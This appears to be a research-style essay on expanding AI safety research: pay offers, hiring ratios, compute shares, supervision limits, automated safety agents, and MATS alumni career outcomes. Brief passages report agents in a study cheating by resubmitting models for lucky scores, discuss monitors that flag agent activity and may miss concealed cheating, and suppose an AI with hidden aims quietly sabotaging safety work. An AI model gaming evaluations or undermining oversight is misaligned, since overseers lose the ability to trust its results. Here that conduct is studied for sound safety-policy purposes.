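Some people would rather hire experienced researchers than wait for training to increase supply. Woods and Ace want charities to recruit senior researchers from capabilities teams by offering much better pay, as AI companies once did to recruit professors. They would offer $500,000 to $1 million, which they think most senior researchers at the laboratories earn, and would also pay for chips.

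By the OpenAI figures, the offer would match a good salary but not the shares. A researcher with a typical package of $1.9 million would take a pay cut of about half or more. Some people would accept that because they worry about AI, but many of them may already have left for safety jobs. Moving researchers could still cost less than ordinary hiring, as long as their old employers don't fill the empty posts. In the earlier worked example, moving 435 people from capabilities to safety improved the ratio as much as adding 500 safety researchers. At $1 million each, the 435 would cost $435 million a year, compared with $625 million for 500 recruits at an elasticity of 1.

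In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) suggested paying people such as the mathematician Terence Tao about $5 million to spend a year on alignment, and up to $1 billion if necessary. A panel of leading alignment researchers would choose whom to invite. Recruits would begin with a two-week retreat, and those who took a real interest could stay for a fellowship. A university that lent a professor might get an endowment.

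An offer of $5 million looks less ridiculous now. It is about 1.6 times the average package at OpenAI's British office in 2025. Infobae reports that researchers sometimes earn more than $10 million a year, and Meta has reportedly offered a few people up to $1 billion. A mathematician who doesn't care about money may still find the offer just as easy to refuse, but it would no longer stand out to a leading AI researcher.

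Such a fellowship would barely change a ratio. Fifty fellows would cost $250 million and move a field of 1,000 safety and 10,000 capabilities researchers from 1:10 to 1:9.5. The plan makes sense only if talent is very uneven. If an ordinary recruit costs $1.25 million in pay, a $5 million fellow has to be worth four of them. Larsen and colleagues thought the best alignment researchers might be worth more than 50 median ones. If one fellow in ten were that good and the rest produced nothing, the average would be five, just enough to justify the cost. If only one in twenty were that good, the average would be 2.5, and ordinary recruits would be better value.

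Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expected it to fail. He argued that famous geniuses tend to come from fields where people quickly learn whether an answer is right, and that alignment isn't such a field. Such geniuses might not see where the real difficulties are, and their funders couldn't tell good work from bad. Colbourn replied that somebody should test this rather than assume it. That seems fair for a small trial, since a few fellows would cost less than many research grants, but it is a weak argument for a large programme if the funders can't judge the trial's results.

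Colbourn also worried that fellows would get used to wealth and move to capabilities research, or decide that the danger was exaggerated. He would ask them for a rough research plan before the fellowship began. His one encouraging case was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been reluctant to work on alignment without a suitable technical problem. Aaronson took it up after readers of his blog asked what it would take and OpenAI made him a serious offer. Asking costs very little, so it ought to come before offering millions. By the time Colbourn published the proposal, he had failed to find an organisation to run it and had come to think a worldwide halt to AGI development was more urgent.

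The forum post *Convincing All Capability Researchers* repeats a commenter's idea of paying the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers can't refute. The commenter thought everyone would accept except about 20 industry researchers with enormous salaries. The commenter expected the researchers to fail, which would make them more likely to tell colleagues that alignment was a real unsolved problem.

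That guess is now out of date. The average package in OpenAI's London office comes to about $0.8 million over three months, so the offer would still appeal to many employees there. But someone on $10 million a year earns $2.5 million in three months, and the thousand most respected researchers now include many more than 20 people with very high pay. Researchers who took leave might also lose shares or bonuses.

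The plan is an expensive way to buy research. A thousand people working for three months provide 250 researcher-years, all from beginners, at $4 million each. Their absence would delay the threshold in the worked example by about nine days. The plan therefore has to justify its billion dollars by persuading people, and readers of the post doubted that it would. One expected a thousand researchers to come back with reasons for thinking they had solved the problem, without having understood why it was hard. Another replied that judges could decide in advance what would count as progress, but sceptics might not trust the judges.

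Employers would also object, because they have contracts to fulfil, and they could forbid their staff to take part. A reader suggested staggering the leave over two years, which would disrupt the laboratories less and let each group learn from the one before. Others wanted to begin with the 50 most influential researchers, or with just a few. The cheapest alternative in the discussion was to talk to researchers. One reader thought ten hours of conversation would give him a decent chance of convincing someone who hadn't thought much about the question. Someone objected that he wouldn't have time for more than 10,000 AI researchers. But talking to the thousand in the proposal would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. That would be worth trying before anyone spent a billion dollars, even if he persuaded only a few of them.

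The largest proposal, which Kwa (2021) listed in a comment on *What's the GiveDirectly of longtermism & existential risk?*, is to pay AI researchers to do slightly useful alignment research, or even nothing, instead of advancing capabilities. He thought this could easily absorb up to the low tens of billions of dollars a year, beyond which it would turn into buying start-ups. He also mentioned spending hundreds of billions on stakes in companies such as Google and Nvidia, but called that "horrendously inefficient".

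A budget of $20 billion a year would pay 40,000 people $0.5 million each. At $1.9 million each, OpenAI's approximate average, it would pay about 10,500, nearly as many as the entire staff of the four laboratories in Olson's column. It would probably pay for fewer, because people would ask for more once a buyer was trying to hire almost everyone. Laboratories would raise their own offers and look for other recruits. The buyer would also have to decide who counts as a capabilities researcher, and a standing offer of $1.9 million a year to give up capabilities work would give people a strong incentive to start doing it.

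### Who would pay

If a law required a set share of a laboratory's staff to work on safety, the laboratory would pay first. It could then pass the cost to its owners by issuing shares, to customers by raising prices, or to its capabilities teams by cutting their budgets. Only the budget cuts would directly slow capabilities research. A rule that matches new safety hires to capabilities hires would spread the expense over several years. If the rule also required the laboratory to fill the safety post first, the largest cost may be the money it loses by launching products late because it couldn't hire engineers.

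A large laboratory could afford a hiring ratio. Világgazdaság, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion. Five hundred more safety researchers at $3.4 million each would cost $1.7 billion, or 13 percent of that revenue and 5 percent of that spending. OpenAI has told investors that it expects its stock awards to grow by about $3 billion every year until 2030, according to NDTV Profit. The 500 researchers would cost a little over half of one year's increase. Cost is a bigger obstacle for a small company, which would have to offer similar pay and may not have rich investors.

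A spending target as high as the one Bengio and colleagues proposed would be harder to meet with people alone. If half of OpenAI's $34 billion went on research and development, a third of that would be $5.7 billion, enough for nearly 1,700 safety researchers at $3.4 million each. That is almost three times as many as McAleese counted in technical safety work worldwide, so most of the money would have to go on compute, at least at first. Setting the target as a share of compute makes this explicit, and the chips have to come from either the laboratory's customers or its capabilities researchers.

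Taxpayers and donors would pay for posts outside the companies, and their budgets are much smaller. Woods and Ace report that the technical safety team at Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, gave away $140 million last year. That would cover about 280 researchers at $0.5 million each, or 41 at the full laboratory cost. More money may be coming, since the OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI shares worth $180 billion. But Woods and Ace would spend much of it on media campaigns and lobbying, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk and they doubt that safety research can absorb billions. The foundation could also reduce the value of the shares it planned to sell if it paid for a programme that slowed OpenAI down.

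A ratio that applied only to laboratories would also raise costs for other employers. Suppose a nonprofit pays 50 safety researchers $200,000 each, and competition from the laboratories raises the going rate by half. The nonprofit would have to find another $5 million a year or let some of them go. If those researchers moved to the laboratories, the total number of safety researchers would stay the same.

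## How much an extra safety researcher adds

When a laboratory spends $3.4 million on an extra safety researcher for a year, how much progress she adds depends on whether her work builds on her colleagues', whether anyone has time to supervise her, and how many chips she can use.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that safety researchers' efforts add together. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), he wrote that if they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. But each gifted newcomer he saw pursued a new direction. Paul Christiano's research didn't speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and later arrivals sped up neither. Soares thought that good assistants might double the speed of one leading researcher. He didn't expect the leaders to combine their efforts,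 and he considered this healthy for a young field.

Suppose a line of research takes its leader 20 years alone or 10 years with good help, and each line has a 10 percent chance of being right. With 10 leaders working on independent lines, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one line is right, and with 20 leaders the chance rises to 88 percent. The extra leaders make success more likely, but even with good help the answer still takes 10 years, which is too late if dangerous systems arrive in five.

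Soares's argument applies better to people who choose research directions than to people who carry them out, most of whom don't need a theory of their own. He also bases it on his impression of a few prominent researchers, several of them theorists. His argument gives good reason to doubt that 500 recruits would solve the conceptual problems 50 percent faster, but much less reason to doubt that they would run more experiments.

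### Too few people to supervise

Researchers who are happy to follow someone else's plan still need someone to provide it. MATS Research, which runs fellowships in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, even when there is money to hire more.

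Organisations respond by rarely hiring anyone who needs much help. They look for people who can choose their own problems and contribute immediately, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Some interviewees thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

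Suppose that ten of the 50 safety researchers at the hypothetical laboratory are senior, and that each can supervise four people. They are already fully occupied supervising the other 40. The laboratory needs 200 recruits to reach a ratio of 1:4, and 40 of them would have to be senior to supervise the other 160. If it hired 200 juniors instead, it would report the same ratio, but each senior researcher would have to supervise 24 people.

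The shortage of supervisors limits the field's growth rate more than its eventual size, because juniors become supervisors. If one junior in twenty became senior each year and every senior researcher supervised four juniors, the number of supervisors would grow by 20% a year. A hiring ratio that rises gradually could match that pace.

MATS Research also found that some larger organisations, by contrast, had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. A hiring ratio would help most there, since it would force managers to approve the positions.

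These findings are impressions from interviews at organisations that MATS Research chose itself, and MATS runs the kind of programme its interviewees say the field needs. The reported shortage of supervisors is still believable, because hiring managers have little reason to invent it, but nobody has measured how many juniors a senior researcher can supervise.

### Why a small field may still have high returns

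Diminishing returns can make an extra researcher especially valuable in a small field, because few people have yet tried the obvious ideas.

Suppose that each doubling of the number of safety researchers reduces the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Going from 600 to 1,200 researchers then does as much good as going from 6,000 to 12,000, with a tenth as many recruits. One more researcher reduces the chance by about 0.0024 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 42,000, when there are 600, and by a tenth as much when there are 6,000.

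A one-in-42,000 reduction in the chance of catastrophe is a lot when the catastrophe could kill billions of people. The average contribution per researcher is much larger, though. Growing from one researcher to 600 takes a little over nine doublings, so under the same assumption the field has reduced the chance by about nine percentage points, or 0.015 points per person, which is more than six times what the next recruit adds. A funder who divides the field's total contribution by its headcount will therefore pay too much for new staff.

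The weak point is the assumption that the next doubling will be worth as much as the first ones were. It could be worth less if early researchers took the easiest problems, or more if a field needs a few hundred people before it can check its own results and train newcomers properly.

### Researchers without compute

Some recruits add little simply because they have to wait for chips. A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters. Let L be the number of researchers and C the compute they share, each as a multiple of today's level. Research output, also as a multiple of today's, is

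[½ × L^r + ½ × C^r]^(1/r),

where r describes how well one can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). This is the percentage by which an employer would change its ratio of compute to researchers if their relative price changed by one percent. At an elasticity of zero, extra people are useless without extra chips. The higher the elasticity, the better people can make up for missing chips, for example by designing smaller experiments.

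The table holds compute fixed. Its middle column matches the case where the hypothetical laboratory grew from 50 to 200 safety researchers but kept the same chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 4 times the researchers | Output with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2.6 | 2.3 | 36 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 51 |

At elasticities of 0.5 or more, four times the staff produces between 1.6 and 2.5 times the research, and at lower elasticities it produces less. Quadrupling the compute as well would quadruple output at every elasticity. A laboratory that adopts a hiring ratio without increasing safety's compute therefore loses much of the research its new safety staff could do.

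In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, but the estimate fell to about zero when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Quadrupling the number of researchers would multiply output by 2.3 under the first estimate and wouldn't increase it under the second. Data from four companies can't settle the question, and they cover AI research in general, not safety research specifically.

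The right figure probably differs between kinds of safety work. A theorist hardly needs chips, but a researcher who trains models to hide a flaw and then tests whether colleagues can find it needs a lot of them. No laboratory will employ a hundred times as many people, so the last column has little bearing on hiring, but it will matter a great deal once AI agents can do the work.

### Moving compute instead of people

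Gan models what happens when a laboratory moves compute between uses, leaving researchers out. He starts from the split already described, with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. In the model, the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so halving its share cuts the pace to about 71 percent of its original level.

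The delay is even smaller because the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months in the scenario. Halving the research share lengthens the time between automated coding and AI that outperforms the top experts from 18 months to 22.1, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the same cut would add 7.5 months.

Safety has diminishing returns too. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example what a laboratory learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute. With s as safety's share in percent, the rate of learning relative to the starting rate is

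½ + ½ × √(s / 5).

Raising safety's share from 5 to 10 percent increases the rate by about a fifth. To double the rate, safety's share would have to rise to 45 percent, which is the share customers start with.

Raising safety's share from 5 to 10 percent means taking five percentage points from either customers or capability research. If they come from customers, the period still lasts 18 months, and by the end the laboratory has learned what would have taken 21.7 months at the old rate. If they come from capability research, the period lasts about 18 days longer, and the laboratory learns what would have taken 22.4 months. The second option produces more knowledge, but it also means longer exposure to danger and a longer wait for better models.

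Whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research depends mostly on what happens to the chips when capability research ends. In the scenario, it ends once the laboratory reaches the top level, which frees half of the laboratory's compute. If those chips can serve customers immediately, customers' share of compute jumps to 95 percent. Slowing capability research would delay that gain, so customers lose less by giving up some compute now. If the chips can't serve customers, perhaps because the laboratory built them for training, customers lose much less from a delay, and capability research should give up some compute as well. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after capability research ends.

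Gan compares taking compute from research with taking it from customers when safety already has 14.8 percent of compute. A unit taken from research removes 25 percent more of the danger. If the freed chips can serve customers at once, customers also lose 68 percent more in services when the unit comes from research, so taking it from customers removes more danger relative to the services lost. If the chips can't do so, customers lose about 6 percent less, and taking the unit from research is better on both measures.

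Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on research's share of compute. Above 64 percent, a small cut to research causes so little delay that the chips should come from there, however useful they would be to customers. Gan reads Anthropic's share filing as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that were research, extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

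The timing of safety work affects how much it reduces risk. If safety gets a constant 14.8 percent of compute, taken from customers' share, the scenario's probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. The best schedule Gan found with the same loss to customers, equal to about two months of service, lowers it to 51 percent. That schedule gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and returns it to 5 percent by the middle of the capability range. This works better because early safety knowledge reduces every later danger, and customers give up less early on, when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

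These percentages describe a conditional scenario and are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would reduce that figure to 40 percent. He therefore assumes that safety research works and calculates how and when to pay for it. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. If the danger continues after the laboratory reaches the top level, a constant safety share at the same cost to customers leaves the probability above 99 percent.

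The comparison between schedules is more useful than the percentages. If safety's share of compute jumped from 5 percent to more than a third overnight, each safety researcher would have about seven times as many chips, and few teams could use them well. To follow such a schedule, a laboratory would need to hire and train people before the critical period began, or have AI agents that could use the chips instead.

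### When agents do the research

AI agents already do a good deal of the research at Anthropic. In its September 2026 measurements, the company counted AI as "leading" a piece of work if it could complete most of it from a short instruction while a person supervised. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It did none of the measured work without people. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

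Mint also reports that in one week of July, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the AI-driven portion. The ratio of safety compute to everything else was therefore about 1:16 overall and 1:7 for AI-driven work. If the agents were divided the same way as the AI-driven compute, 3,600 of them would be working on safety, about 30 for each of the 119 safety employees that Glass.ai counted at the company.

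The safety shares are rough estimates. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that Anthropic considers them conservative, and that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute. Gan adds that the 6 percent depends on best-effort labels. It also isn't quite clear from the press what the figures measure. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the compute as going to safety monitoring, which would be a narrower category than safety work.

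Agents can do some kinds of safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test from April 2026 in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97 percent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked roughly ten times as many hours, but each hour cost $22.50, much less than an hour of a person's work.

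In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again.

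Chen and colleagues scored each method on a safety benchmark by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, never saw the test questions, and didn't know that an additional benchmark existed.

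For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further check.

They then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

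Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human participants submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but a second try might have fixed that. The participants may also have been weaker or less motivated than the best researchers at the laboratories. The study shows that many attempts by agents can beat one careful attempt by a person, but it doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher.

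Another of its experiments casts more doubt on the value of hiring researchers for this sort of work. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without one, and both groups ended up with similar scores. The experiment detected no benefit from an extra person's suggestions on these problems.

People still had to decide what to measure. When the agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so someone had to choose several good benchmarks. Agents also can't optimize for a benchmark that nobody has built, so they can't use this method to fix faults that are new, rare or visible only over days of work. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the fixes would survive heavy further training on other tasks.

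On flattery, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, taken from the existing literature. Sharing results seemed to help, since the agents closed 23 percent of the gap with the shared forum and 17 percent without it, but each figure comes from a single run. A thousand agents don't seem equivalent to a thousand independent researchers because their work overlaps, as human researchers' work does.

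The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of these cases became a reported method. That is reassuring about these agents, which weren't trying hard to hide their cheating, but it is little evidence that a monitor would catch a system that was. People would have to investigate such a system, and they are already short of time. Mint reports that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and passes about 50 of them to humans.

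AI tools change which people are worth hiring. In interviews, MATS Research heard that experienced engineers get much more out of these tools than juniors do, because they notice bad code that juniors accept. Its interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good problems and judge the results. AI agents may therefore worsen the shortage of senior researchers before they relieve it.

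### Which research speeds up first

If AI agents sped up safety and capabilities research equally, the balance between them wouldn't change. Many people expect capabilities research to speed up first, because its results are easier to measure and bring in money. An AI system with hidden aims might also help with capabilities research while secretly undermining the safety research meant to expose it.

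Chen and colleagues have a related worry about their own method. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and was easy to score, but faults that appear only when a model works alone for several days need long, expensive tests. They think alignment research may improve more slowly than capability, though they don't expect it to stop.

Whether AI speeds up safety or capabilities research first could matter more than any feasible hiring ratio. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 safety researchers finish 10,000 researcher-years of work before 10,000 capabilities researchers reach the threshold in year ten. With the same headcounts, if AI makes capabilities researchers ten times as productive after year five but doesn't speed up safety research, the remaining capabilities work takes six months, and safety researchers finish only 5,500 researcher-years.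 If AI speeds up both tenfold, the safety total is 10,000 again, though the threshold arrives four and a half years early. If it speeds up only safety research tenfold, the total is 55,000.

Safety research could keep up with capabilities research, for several reasons. Capabilities research often needs huge training runs, while much safety research uses less compute. If people and chips are poor substitutes for each other, the table above suggests that a hundred times the labour might only double capabilities output. Progress in capabilities also gets harder to measure as systems improve, because a test made of week-long tasks takes a long time to run. Some safety work, such as generating thousands of attempted attacks for a monitor to catch, benefits from quantity even if most attempts are mediocre.

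AI will probably speed up some kinds of safety research much more than others. Agents can already search for ways to fix known faults, and they are good at repeating experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Theoretical work on what makes a mind trustworthy has no such test. A laboratory could automate the measurable work and announce that safety research had sped up tenfold without making any progress on the theoretical work, which is the part that Soares worries about.

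### People, compute or agents as the target

The headcount ratio becomes less informative as AI agents take over the work. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory, with 50 safety and 1,000 capabilities researchers, gives each capabilities researcher 30 agents and each safety researcher three. Its headcount ratio is still 1:20, but if an agent did as much work as a person, the ratio of work would be 200 to 31,000, or 1:155.

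| Target | What it covers well | What it misses | How a laboratory could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Judgement and supervision | Chips and agents | Rename existing staff |
| Compute | Experiments and the running of agents | Research that needs thought more than chips | Run large safety jobs of little value |
| Agent work | The growing automated part of research | Human judgement and the quality of results | Start more agents or divide tasks into smaller ones |

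Agent work is the hardest measure to define, though it seems like the natural replacement for headcount. Agents cost little to start, so 30,000 of them could become 60,000 without any more research getting done. Counting the tasks that AI leads is better, but somebody has to rate them. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to judge AI's own work.

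A compute share avoids most of this, because agents need compute to run. If safety has 10 percent of research compute, its agents and experiments must fit within that 10 percent, however many agents the laboratory starts. It is also the only target here for which Gan offers a way to calculate who should pay. He finds that a regulator can set a safety share with little loss (less than 0.15 points of catastrophe probability in his scenario), even without knowing how productive safety research will be. The loss reaches 5.9 points when safety work also advances capabilities, so auditors would still need to examine the projects themselves.

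Governments could also target the dangerous activity itself. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think that if governments have to slow AI down, they should first specify when automated research becomes a severe risk. Beyond that point, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This avoids counting thousands of harmless jobs as capabilities work. But it depends on governments recognising that point early enough, and safety teams that start growing only then would miss the early period in which their work is worth most.

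For a laboratory that wants a rule today, a minimum share of research compute for safety looks like a better main target than a headcount ratio. It should come with a smaller staffing requirement, such as enough senior safety researchers to choose the benchmarks and investigate what the monitors flag. At a laboratory like Anthropic, where software flags one record in 2,000 for human review, a few more people who can read those records carefully may be worth more than many junior researchers hired to reach a 1:4 ratio.

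## Where safety researchers come from and where they go

A laboratory that wants more people who can read such records will often recruit them from capabilities teams, because few others have the experience. It will also hire people who have never worked in AI, and some of its safety researchers will later leave for capabilities jobs. Each of these moves affects the headcount ratio differently.

In a hypothetical field with 1,000 safety and 10,000 capabilities researchers, the ratio is 1:10. If 100 people who are new to AI take up safety work, the ratio rises to 1:9.1. If the 100 come from capabilities teams, it rises to 1:9 if nobody fills their old posts, or 1:9.1 if employers fill them all. If 100 safety researchers move to capabilities, the ratio falls to about 1:11.2.

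It isn't always clear who counts as a new safety researcher. Recruiting a physics student for safety takes someone away from capabilities if she would otherwise have joined a capabilities team, even though she never appears on that team's staff list. MATS, the fellowship programme that reported the shortage of supervisors, asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done without it. About 21 percent mentioned a job at a technology company that doesn't work on alignment, and 24 percent mentioned doing alignment research alone, without a mentor. The second group would have counted as safety researchers anyway, so the programme may have made them better researchers without increasing the number of people in the field.

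Newcomers also need time to learn. One participant in a forum discussion, who expected AI to outperform the top human experts by 2028, guessed that about half of the people who start in AI safety over the following year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Others replied that many recruits do useful work in less than a year, and that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. Experienced people from capabilities teams have less to learn, which is a reason to recruit them even if their old employers replace them immediately.

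### A model of the flows

The three flows fit into a small accounting model. Suppose a share d of new safety researchers come from capabilities work, their old employers replace a share r of those, and a share m of all the new safety researchers later move to capabilities. For each safety hire, the number of safety researchers changes by

1 − m,

and the number of capabilities researchers changes by

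m − d(1 − r).

In a hypothetical case, 30% of safety hires come from capabilities teams (d = 0.3), those teams refill 80% of the vacated posts (r = 0.8), and 10% of safety hires later move to capabilities (m = 0.1). For every 100 safety hires, capabilities teams lose 30 people and replace 24, a net loss of six. Ten of the 100 later move to capabilities, so safety gains 90 researchers and capabilities gains four.

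The table changes one number at a time. Its last column shows the ratio after 500 hires in the field that started at 1:10.

| What changes | Safety, per 100 hires | Capabilities, per 100 hires | Ratio after 500 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +90 | +4 | 1:6.9 |
| No hires come from capabilities (d = 0) | +90 | +10 | 1:6.9 |
| 60% of hires do (d = 0.6) | +90 | −2 | 1:6.9 |
| Employers replace nobody (r = 0) | +90 | −20 | 1:6.8 |
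| Employers replace everybody (r = 1) | +90 | +10 | 1:6.9 |
| Nobody moves to capabilities later (m = 0) | +100 | −6 | 1:6.6 |
| 30% do (m = 0.3) | +70 | +24 | 1:7.5 |
| 50% do (m = 0.5) | +50 | +44 | 1:8.2 |

Where the hires come from and the replacement rate barely affect the ratio, because a difference of 20 people is small among 10,000. Later moves to capabilities matter more, mainly because they reduce the gain in safety researchers. Even so, the ratio would fall below 1:10 only if more than 91 of every 100 hires left for capabilities.

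People who think acceleration does more harm will be more concerned about this. If one unit of capabilities research cancels one unit of safety research (X = 1 in the earlier notation), the hires do net harm once about 53 percent of them move to capabilities. If it cancels ten units, as in Gooen and Shovelain's pessimistic example, the threshold is about 15 percent, which makes m worth measuring carefully.

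The model treats replacement inconsistently. In it, employers usually refill a post when a capabilities researcher leaves, but every safety researcher who takes a capabilities post counts as an addition. If the laboratory would have hired someone else for 80 percent of those posts, the ten people who move add only two to the total, and the number of capabilities researchers falls by four for every 100 safety hires instead of rising by four.

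It also ignores timing. If 3 percent of safety researchers move to capabilities each year, about a quarter will have moved after ten years, so a survey taken soon after they start will find a low m. But someone who leaves after five years has still done five years of safety research, and a count of where people end up omits that work.

### What became of MATS alumni

The best-documented figure for m comes from MATS's *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024). In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, held from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (about 46 percent) replied. Of these, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad aims), and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only 1.4 percent worked on capabilities.

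That is one person out of 72, so the true share could plausibly be as high as about 7 percent. The roughly 85 alumni who didn't reply may also differ from those who did. If a tenth of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share for all alumni would be about 6 percent.

MATS first published a figure of 7 percent, or five people. It then removed two who had not finished the programme in time to be included and two who had answered only in September 2024. Restoring the two late respondents gives three out of 74, or 4.1 percent, but MATS thought this would be misleading because the statistics left out other alumni who had answered late.

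MATS also published how the three described their jobs. One worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", one worked at an incubator with start-ups meant to boost AI safety, and one was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Only the last job is plainly capabilities work. The first could count as half safety and half capabilities, and the second may be entirely safety work. Alumni on the safety teams of AI companies generally ticked the alignment box, though some also ticked capabilities.

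Newer figures are higher. Someone at MATS has since said that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role, which means about 11 percent of alumni in either field work in capabilities. MATS had about 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If all of them worked in one field or the other, about 50 would be in capabilities at that ratio.

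An independent researcher reviewed more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 4.5 percent worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The count was quick, done partly with AI tools and partly by eye. It presumably includes some people who don't do capabilities research, such as policy staff, and it leaves out capabilities work at smaller companies.

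Another survey may not settle the matter. MATS collected answers from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, but according to an analysis of the results, people chose whether to reply and the sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. Such a survey is most likely to miss people who took pretraining jobs and drifted away from the community. For now, roughly 5 to 10 percent seems a more sensible value for m than 1.4 percent, but nobody has followed enough people for long enough to say what it will be after ten years.

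A count taken on a single date can also miss researchers' later moves. John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. He left Anthropic in February 2025 and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that builds general-purpose AI. He would have counted as a gain for safety in December 2024 but as a loss in March 2025.

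### People who can't find safety jobs

Before most of these data existed, participants in a forum thread on field-building (recruiting and training people for AI safety) tried to guess the ratio. One estimated, without much confidence, that university groups and similar programmes produced about 20 units of safety research for each unit of capabilities research, with a range from 10 to 50. A second would have been surprised by a ratio as good as 20:1, or even 10:1, because they had met people who went through safety programmes, couldn't or wouldn't get safety jobs, and ended up working on capabilities. A third had heard MATS scholars joke that they would have to work on capabilities too.

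This suggests that m depends on the number of safety jobs as well as on people's convictions. Someone who has spent a year learning to train and test language models can work in either safety or capabilities. If training programmes grow faster than safety teams, the people who can't find safety jobs may take capabilities jobs instead. A hiring ratio would help because it creates safety jobs. Paying for training alone could make the problem worse, at least until those jobs exist.

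But more jobs wouldn't help everyone, because organisations short of supervisors would still turn many juniors away. Ryan Kidd, who became chief executive of MATS in 2026, said in the podcast interview that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that one manager there had 18 people reporting to them. The applicants such a team rejects may be good engineers, and a capabilities team may want to hire them.

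### Kidd's defence of MATS

In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), Kidd answered critics who thought programmes like his were supplying staff to the companies they worried about. He argued that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway. The median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth were undergraduates.

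He added that MATS tries to deter people who mainly want a career in AI. It advertises largely through AI safety groups and job boards, asks applicants difficult questions about safety, and pays much less than an industry internship. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and in the 2024 survey 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without one.

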